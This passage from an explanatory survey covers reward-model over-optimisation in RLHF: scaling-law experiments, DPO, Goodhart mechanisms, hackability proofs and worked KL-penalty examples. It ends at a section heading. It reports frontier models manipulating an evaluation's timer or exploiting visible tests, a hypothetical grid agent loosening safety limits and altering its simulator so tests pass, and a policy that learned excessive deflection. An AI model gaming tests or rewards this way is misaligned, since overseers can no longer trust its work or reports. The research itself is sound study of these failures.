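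A newer experiment found that policy size can matter a good deal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, with other language models judging which of two stories was better. When a judge with 4 billion parameters reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest policies kept improving until near the end of roughly 460 training steps. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320, and one with 8 billion at around step 130, although the largest also reached the highest peak. When the judge did not reason first, larger policies reached higher quality and did not show this early decline. These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because they locate the peaks by training step and not by KL divergence, but they suggest that a stopping point found with a small policy may be too late for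 a larger one.

### More accurate reward models can train worse policies

Gao and colleagues found that reward models that did equally well on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well, whatever their size. This is weak evidence for the usual practice of judging reward models on such comparisons.

The story-writing experiment suggests that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. They then used the gold model's choices to train judges of five sizes. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. The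 ratings of these policies also fell less after the peak, by an average of 60 points on the Elo scale used in chess, compared with 130 for policies trained with reasoning judges.

The same thing happened within the training of a single reasoning judge, where a version that was 79.2% accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3% accurate. Raychev and colleagues do not conclude that reasoning is harmful, because they also used different training methods for the two kinds of judge. But their results support the objection that accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is measured on the wrong responses. The judges learned from stories written by people, but had to judge stories written by a policy that was changing during training.

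### Reward models trained on separate halves of the data

Developers can look for over-optimisation without a gold model. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one, the training reward model, and scored the results with the other, the test reward model. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model gave higher scores than the test reward model did. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

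This result shows two scores drifting apart, not a measured fall in quality, although it is often cited as an example of over-optimisation. The test could also miss a real fall in quality. The two reward models learned from different comparisons, so the test can reveal chance patterns that only one of them picked up. But if crowdworkers favoured long or agreeable answers in both halves of the data, both reward models would learn to do the same, and their scores would rise together as the answers got worse. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same way. Agreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that a policy is still improving, though disagreement is a good reason to look more closely.

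Crowdworkers also compared versions of the policy from different points in training. They preferred the later versions by a wide margin, but the improvement did not match the reward models' predictions. This may be partly because good answers are harder to tell apart. One reward model picked the preferred response 74% of the time when the responses came mostly from early models, but only 67% of the time when they came from models that had gone through RLHF. Reward models thus become less reliable as the policy gets better, even before it produces anything strange.

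An earlier stage of the project showed that a policy can be over-optimised in one respect and under-optimised in another. Many of the policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. When Bai and colleagues scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the policy's harmlessness scores were at the extreme upper end of the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and scores well on harmlessness. Stopping training earlier would have limited the excessive caution but left the model less helpful than it could have been. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of prompts that called for help.

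### Training without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit, and with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 then judged how often the summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

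With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the constraint was loose, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the least affected of the three methods. Quality still declined when responses were penalised for length, the most obvious feature to exploit.

When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a peak followed by a decline, and suggest that the square-root scale is useful, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right.

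Over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model because the comparisons leave the scores of many responses undetermined. DPO in effect treats the policy as its own reward model. A response's implied score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by a constant. Training adjusts these scores to match the human choices, but it directly controls only the scores of responses that appear in the comparisons.

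Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and raters compared only the first two and split evenly between them. DPO's loss is at its minimum as long as the first two are equally likely. They could each have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to zero, with nearly all the probability on the third response, which no rater has seen. In small simulated tasks, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability onto unseen responses. They also found that a DPO or SLiC model's accuracy at ranking responses was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

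### How much further extra data lets developers go

Gao's experiment showed that more comparisons help, but it did not produce a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If a developer has M comparisons and allows the policy to move K nats from the reference policy, then the best achievable gain in quality grows in proportion to

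√min(log M, K)

Suppose response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A budget of K nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of eᴷ responses, and the best of that many is about σ√(2K) better than average. Improvement is limited to about this amount even if the reward model is perfect.

The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In the simplified model behind the proof, comparisons say nothing about responses that do not appear in them, so a policy can expect only average quality from any of those. The best it can do is find the best of the 2M responses in the data, and that gives a gain of about σ√(2 log 2M). Whichever limit is lower determines the result. The full formula also includes p, the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a particular prompt:

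gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can come within a constant factor of this limit when pM is large enough.

The formula levels off where Gao's curves turn down, because it describes the best result possible with a given amount of data. The proxy in the proof scores every response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so the highest-scoring response is, on average, as good as its score. A reward model trained in practice has no such guarantee. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating the height of the peak than for predicting what happens beyond it.

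To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score. They also tried an idealised version of reinforcement learning, in which they reweighted existing responses by their proxy scores instead of training a policy.

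With the smallest proxy and best-of-n, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. With labels randomised so that about a third differed from the gold model's choices, log M did slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy, at 95.4% against 95.1%. √log M had a clear advantage with the larger proxies and noiseless labels. The experiment gives strong evidence that the benefit of data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact form of the curve.

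On either account, extra data helps little. If p is 1 and the KL budget is not the limiting factor, using 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by 40%. Doubling the data again would add less than 3%. These figures apply only to more comparisons of the same kind, and better labels or comparisons chosen to expose a particular error might help much more.

The recommended optimisation budget, K, is around log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the possible improvement unused, and with a larger one the policy starts to rely on scores that the data can't support. Because the budget grows logarithmically, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. The absolute budget is harder to determine because it depends on p, a simplified measure of how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the rule would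 allow about 12.6 nats, or the best of about 800,000 responses. If only one response in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, it would allow 5.7 nats, or the best of about 800. A developer would need experiments to know which figure is closer to the truth.

The experiment increased M by adding new prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results may not hold for collecting more comparisons on the same prompts.

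### Other possible curves

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways quality can change as optimisation continues with methods such as best-of-n. It can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or fall at first and then rise.

Quality can improve steadily even when the proxy is incorrect. Wahi gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It is wrong about every response but ranks them all correctly, so choosing the highest score always means choosing the best response. Errors matter when they change the ranking, especially among the highest-scoring responses.

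Khalaf and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 choices made by a gold reward model, adding 25% label noise in half of the conditions. They applied best-of-n to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. The usual rise and fall in quality was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data. In some runs, however, quality declined as soon as n went above one, so the best choice was not to optimise against that proxy. In a few others, quality stayed flat or fell at small and moderate n, then suddenly improved at large n. They call this reward grokking and leave its cause for future research.

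These exceptions matter to a developer who wants to stop optimising at the peak. An early decline could mean that the proxy is useless or that improvement will come later, and an early rise is little guide to how long quality will keep improving. The proxies in this experiment were tiny by current standards, so the unusual curves may be rarer with better reward models. Even so, a developer can't assume that a new reward model will follow Gao's formulas.

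### When the gold model is wrong

A gold reward model is itself a proxy. Gao's gold model was trained on labellers' comparisons, so if the labellers favoured confident or long-winded answers, the experiment's measure of quality included that bias. Gao and colleagues recognise this as the main limitation of their work. Their curves measure only what goes wrong between the labels and the reward model, and leave out any failure of the labels to reflect people's intentions.

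The riddle about holes and water shows the difference. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer that described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". By the experiment's own standard, the extra optimisation had improved the answer to this prompt, but most people would say "A sponge" was better.

The story-writing experiment had the same problem. In one setting where verdict-only judges did well, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. The gold model still rated these stories highly, perhaps because it compared stories in pairs and could not penalise repetition across the set. Raychev and colleagues also used a different language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred stories from policies trained with verdict-only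 judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The advantage measured by the gold model may therefore partly reflect that model's own biases.

If the gold model and the proxy share some errors, real quality will probably peak before the gold score does, and an experiment that compares the two models will make optimisation look safer than it is. But many of the proxies were much smaller than the reward models a developer would use today, which makes optimisation look more dangerous. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the published curves are a poor guide to how many training steps or nats a particular product can tolerate.

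Quality can also rise and then fall when it is measured without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports best-of-n results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. With several different reward models choosing the responses, performance first improved as n grew and then got worse. Performance was measured by correct answers, so the decline can't be explained by one reward model disagreeing with another.

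## When optimising an imperfect proxy must do harm

Most of the measured curves rise and then fall, but some keep rising and a few fall from the start. Such experiments can't show whether a decline is inevitable, so several researchers have looked for proofs.

In these proofs, harm can mean that a trained policy is worse than its score suggested, worse than the best policy the developer could have had, or worse than the policy the developer started with. Wahi warns that the gap between proxy and true reward may not be largest where true reward falls most. For example, if a policy's score rises by ten points and its quality by two, the gap widens by eight points, but users are better off. If the score rises by one point and quality falls by one, the gap widens by only two points, but users are worse off.

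### Noise that is unrelated to quality

Independent noise makes a score overstate improvements but doesn't make average quality fall, and a formula from Gao and colleagues shows why. If the proxy score X̂ is true quality X plus noise Z, both normally distributed, the average quality of responses with a proxy score of x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If the noise has nine times the variance of quality, responses that score four points above the mean are on average 0.4 points better than the mean. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for other kinds of noise, as long as the noise stays within a narrow range.

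Even here, stricter selection makes the score less informative. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how well a measure correlates with the goal among the options that score highest on it. With normally distributed noise, the correlation within this top group shrinks towards zero as the group gets smaller, though very slowly. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, the correlation is 0.89 across all responses but well under 0.5 within the top millionth. The scores in that group are nearly equal while real quality still varies, so the score is a poor guide to which response is best. The group's average quality still rises as selection gets stricter.

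A reward model doesn't fit these assumptions well, because its errors depend on features such as length, which also affect quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that even when errors are independent, further selection can do harm if very large errors are common enough.

### Which kinds of error can produce a fall

Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on Goodhart's law separates four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

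Regressional Goodhart is a more general form of the noise model. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the tallest players will be better than average, but probably not the best available. The paper suggests using Bayes' rule, which here means marking down extreme scores as the formula above does. This gives a developer realistic expectations, but if all the scores are equally noisy, it doesn't change their order, and training still favours the same responses.

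In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Beyond a certain height, people have trouble running, and a scout who has only seen players of ordinary height has no data on this. Extremal errors can make quality fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute the falls in their experiments mainly to them. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal errors are harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the relationship between proxy and goal can change sharply.

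Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Gao and colleagues suggest that long answers may be better because informative answers tend to be long. A policy that learns to pad its answers then makes them longer but not more informative. They expect this to look like noise in an experiment, with the score rising while quality stays the same. That seems right if the padding is harmless, but quality falls if readers have to search through it to find the answer.

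Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that deliberately games the proxy, which in RLHF would be the policy itself. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. Models have become far more capable since then. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, cites a report by the evaluation organisation METR on frontier models that manipulated an evaluation's timer or exploited tests they could see.

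Ulurmak and Kurban also caution against inferring the mechanism from the symptom. A policy that writes ever longer answers could be an extremal or a causal case, and a developer would need an experiment to tell which. The remedies differ, since comparisons of very long answers would correct a reward model that extrapolates badly, while comparisons of padded and unpadded answers would correct one that rewards length as if it were information.

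### Features that the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that omit something people care about. They describe the state of the world as a list of features, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so not every combination is feasible, and each feature has a minimum value. An optimiser changes the state step by step until it has maximised a proxy that counts only some of the features.

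If this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy counts. The score would rise, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so true utility is highest when each value is 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no value can go below zero. Maximising the proxy brings those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to zero, for a true utility of about 14.1. If revenue and engagement had started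 at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, true utility would have fallen from 18 to 14.1.

The result assumes that features compete for resources, so that increasing one always leaves less for the others. Some features of a chatbot's answers do compete. An answer can't be both very thorough and very short, so a proxy that rewards thoroughness and ignores brevity will tend to produce long answers. Politeness and accuracy hardly compete, so a reward model that rewarded accuracy and ignored politeness would do little to make the policy rude.

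Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved when the loss can grow without limit. Their condition, called compactness, applies to the set of feasible states with at least a given level of utility. Roughly, whatever the level, moving far enough in any direction must lead out of that set. Diminishing returns to each feature can make this true. If compactness holds and the minimum value of an omitted feature is low enough, optimising the proxy with any algorithm eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level.

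### A better condition for failure

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, x and y, which could stand for happiness and beauty. True value is x + y, and the proxy counts only x. Neither feature can go below zero, and a state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32 each, with a true value of about 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is zero and x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25. The table shows one possible route from (3, 3) to the proxy's maximum. On this route, the optimiser first uses the spare resources and then cuts y.

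| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y at its floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first, then falls well below where it started. The last cut gives up a whole unit of y to gain 0.08 units of x. If the optimiser starts at (2, 2) instead, it ends at the same point, but true value rises slightly overall, from 4 to 4.25. True value would still fall along the way if the optimiser raised x to 4 before changing y, since it would reach 6 and then drop to 4.25.

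Compactness holds in this example wherever the optimiser starts, but optimising the proxy from (2, 2) causes no loss of true value because y cannot fall below zero. If y could fall to −5, true value would end at about −0.7. Compactness alone therefore doesn't show that optimising a particular proxy makes things worse, because that also depends on how low the floor on y is.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any true utility with a lower limit, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces the true utility x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state in the same order. The optimiser ends in the same state, and the same states are better or worse than that one, but the compactness condition no longer holds.

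Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Fully optimising the proxy then can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance, which is stricter, holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

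Minimal Balance holds for both starting states in the example because y is 3.32 in the best state. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without y is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Optimising the proxy results in about 2.4 fewer units of value than the best state, so measuring true value is worthwhile for a developer if doing so would reduce value by less than that.

Actual Balance plausibly holds for RLHF. A fine-tuned model already writes answers that are fairly brief, candid and accurate, and a policy with no candour would be worse however well it did on everything else. But Neth's conclusions, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are about the end point of optimisation. They don't show how fast quality declines or whether it improves first, and a developer who stops early may stop before any harm occurs.

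The proposed remedies are hard to apply for the same reason that a proxy was needed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation does no harm if the omitted features stay constant and the proxy weighs the remaining ones correctly. They also show that people can avoid harm by regularly replacing the proxy with one that covers the features that currently matter most, provided the optimiser doesn't waste resources or move too fast. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest strategy is to stop whenever true utility starts to fall, then look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, though that can also be hard to tell when effects are delayed or utility changes for other reasons.

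### Almost every proxy can rank two policies wrongly

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked what would make a proxy safe to optimise, however the optimisation is done. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. If no such move exists, the proxy is unhackable.

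They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much to the owner.

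The safe proxy stops being safe once the robot can choose at random what to clean. One policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point from the proxy and 1 point of true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It earns an average of 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 of true reward, so the better policy scores lower on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that adds up over the steps the policy takes. If the policy can be any probability distribution over actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This remains true even if we consider only policies that come close to the highest reward. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when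 the policy must come from a finite list, but a language model isn't restricted in that way, so its reward model is almost certainly hackable.

This result implies less than it may seem to, because the definition counts any pair of policies ranked in the wrong order, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to produce either one. It also counts cases where a policy with a low proxy score has a high true reward, though a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and that developers have usually managed to avoid it. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment, which amounts to a release guardrail.

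### A reward model can be accurate and still mislead

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a reward model with very low error is good enough, even if it is technically hackable. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with a low average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. A low error that still leads to high regret is called an error-regret mismatch.

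If the data give every possible response some probability, a small enough error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses 100 pieces long, so the rarest has a probability of at most 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰, and no reward model could be accurate enough to keep its error that small.

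For any fixed level of error, a training distribution is unsafe if it gives very little probability to the responses of some bad policy. A reward model can then greatly overrate those responses while its average error barely changes. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers written in ordinary styles. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever appear in the training data, so the reward model could wrongly give it a high score. If there are enough separate bad styles like this, no distribution can cover them all well, so every distribution is unsafe.

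The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of the result for standard RLHF, which includes the penalty. Their proof assumes that every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to produce, which is probably true of any language model.

The idealised formula for training with a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ), shows how this can happen. Suppose the penalty coefficient λ is 0.1 and the reference policy writes a certain harmful response once in a billion times. If the reward model scores that response three points above all others, training multiplies its probability relative to theirs by e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. The optimal policy would write it almost every time. That policy's KL divergence from the reference policy would be about 21 nats, giving a penalty of about 2.1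 points, which is less than the three points gained.

A real training run probably wouldn't find that response directly, because the policy learns only from responses it has sampled. But it could get there gradually if the reward model also overrated similar, more common responses. The proofs don't account for this process and instead assume that the optimiser finds an optimal or near-optimal policy. They also show only that a harmful reward model with a low error exists, not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they consider their results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

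### When the result would be a catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest claim about optimisation. It concerns an agent that knows its environment and pursues, as well as possible, an objective based only on the outcome of its actions. Under the paper's conditions, the agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains a great deal of information about what people want.

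They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set somewhere between the values of two simple cases. In the first, an agent acts without any information about the world or its designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. In the second, a highly capable agent pursues a random goal. It is far more dangerous, because it rearranges the world to achieve something nobody wants.

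Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about people's preferences that an objective needs to keep the agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V, v)

V is the threshold, and v is the average value of pursuing the best objective chosen without any information, plus half a standard deviation. KL(V, v) is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and v. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If p is tiny, the objective has to identify many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

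With a threshold of 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. The comparisons used for InstructGPT contain far less. A ranking of nine responses contains at most 18.5 bits, so rankings for 33,000 prompts contain at most about 610,000. But a reward model starts out as a language model trained on a vast amount of text. That text also carries information about what people value, and 290 megabytes is small compared with it.

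Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far higher. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, where describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes to choose from. But picking out an acceptable outcome takes much less information than describing one completely, unless acceptable outcomes are extremely rare. If 1% of outcomes were acceptable, about 7 bits would be enough. The requirement therefore depends largely on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which nobody knows.

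The theorem also assumes the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes blackouts will dislike them in nearly every future. A second version of the theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between them. Marklund and colleagues argue this may not lower the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

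In the grid example, the proxy rewards the agent for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that sensors trigger, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent couldn't do either of these things. The argument applies less clearly to an ordinary chatbot, because its reward model scores the text of a response and not what happens afterwards. Marklund and colleagues also note that a model with fixed parameters doesn't explicitly optimise any objective after release, and they leave open when such models are safe.

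They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the developer can provide, optimising some proxy by a limited amount does better than acting without information. The proof limits optimisation with a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a harmless starting policy. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, so that choosing between them can help. It supports the idea behind training constraints, but doesn't specify which proxy to use or how much optimisation is safe.

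### Is over-optimisation unavoidable?

Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward model is learned, whereas the reward functions of traditional reinforcement learning are meant to capture the task fully. Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 studies, treat divergence between proxy and target as "an empirical possibility to measure, not an inevitable consequence of stronger optimization".

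Lambert establishes that the proxy is imperfect, but that isn't enough to make quality fall. If the proxy's only flaw is independent, normally distributed noise, optimising it never does harm on average. Quality falls only when the proxy has particular flaws, such as errors that grow on unfamiliar responses or omitted features that compete with the ones it counts. Reward models probably have both, so Lambert is probably right about optimisation without any limit. But developers always stop somewhere, and InstructGPT was much better than its starting model when its developers stopped. Ulurmak and Kurban want to use measurement to settle questions such as whether a particular training run has gone too far.

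The proofs give similarly qualified support to the argument for guardrails, whose third claim was that optimisation moves the policy to where the proxy and the true objective differ. The noise model supports a mild form of this claim, since some of the selection always goes towards errors. Skalse and colleagues, and Fluri and colleagues, show that there are almost always responses or policies on which the two differ, but they don't show that training will reach them. The evidence that it does comes from experiments.

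The fourth claim was that quality falls beyond some point while the score is still rising. The noise model is a counterexample, so this is false as a general law. Under Actual Balance it is true in a limited sense, since quality must at some stage drop below its starting level if optimisation continues to the proxy's maximum. None of the proofs shows where the decline begins, and a developer might run out of money or patience long before reaching it.

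Ulurmak and Kurban describe how to test convincingly for over-optimisation. The developer should vary the strength of optimisation while keeping the base model, the data and the evaluation the same. Quality should be measured without reusing the reward model or its judges, because shared errors could hide a divergence between the reward score and quality. The developer should also repeat the quality measurement, because noise could look like a fall in quality. If stronger optimisation improved both the reward score and independently measured quality across several runs and conditions, that would count against over-optimisation in that case.

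By this standard, Gao's experiments are fairly strong evidence because they varied the amount of optimisation directly, although their gold model was itself a proxy. The Llama 4 episode is weaker evidence because nobody published a comparison of the same model at several strengths of tuning, with quality measured separately.

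## Limits placed on training

If quality falls once a policy has moved too far towards high scores, the obvious guardrail is to limit how far training can move it. The KL penalty in the standard RLHF objective is one such limit, and according to Lambert's textbook, most RLHF projects still used it in 2026. Researchers have proposed many other constraints, but these often stabilise one experiment and are then not used in the next model in the same line of research.

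### The best policy under a KL penalty

The formula that multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ) follows from the training objective in a few steps. For a single prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − λ · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses y. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−λ · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ))]

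The expression under π(y) is almost a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to one. Dividing by their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), fixes this and gives a new policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

The objective is then equal to

λ · log Z − λ · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

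If one response scores *a* points higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(*a*/λ), where λ is the penalty weight. Halving λ squares that factor, so a modest change to the penalty can greatly change the policy.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reward model scores the good and mediocre ones correctly, but gives its highest score to an exploit, a harmful response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples.

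| Response | Reference probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.699 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | −2 | 3 |

The reference policy's expected true value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.699 × 0.5 − 0.001 × 2, or about 0.65. At λ = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by e¹, e⁰·⁵ and e³, which gives 0.815, 1.152 and 0.020. Dividing each by their sum, 1.988, gives probabilities of 0.410, 0.580 and 0.010. The expected true value is then 0.410 + 0.290 − 0.020, or 0.68. The same steps with smaller values of λ give the rest of this table.

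| λ | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.580 | 0.010 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.420 | 0.089 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.089 | 0.028 | 0.883 | 2.75 | −1.66 | 5.79 |

At λ = 0.5, the good response is more common than at λ = 1, but the policy is already worse than the initial policy. At λ = 0.25, the policy mostly produces the exploit.

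Here λ = 1 is about the best setting, and it allows an improvement of only about 0.03. Without the exploit, a developer could lower λ to 0.25 and reach a true value of 0.88. The penalty applies to every departure from the reference policy, good or bad, so the developer has to give up most of the available improvement because of one rare exploit.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The loss from using a proxy in place of the true reward depends on exp(error/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The loss can therefore grow exponentially as the error grows or the penalty weakens. The paper also shows how to predict the true value of the best policy at any λ before any training. A developer samples responses from the reference policy, scores them with both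 the reward model and a more trusted measure, and reweights them by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score. In tests on summarisation and safety, estimates of the reward gain usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt.

Comparing reward models this way takes little computation, but it could easily miss a rare exploit. In the three-response example, 1,000 samples would have a 37% chance of missing the exploit. The developer would then predict a true value of about 0.88 at λ = 0.25, when it is actually −1.66. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates converge more slowly when λ is small, and they did not run experiments on reward hacking. They also found that policies trained with PPO and similar methods earned much less reward than the formula allows at the same KL divergence. A real training run may therefore exploit the reward model less thoroughly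 than the example suggests.

### Whether the penalty is only early stopping

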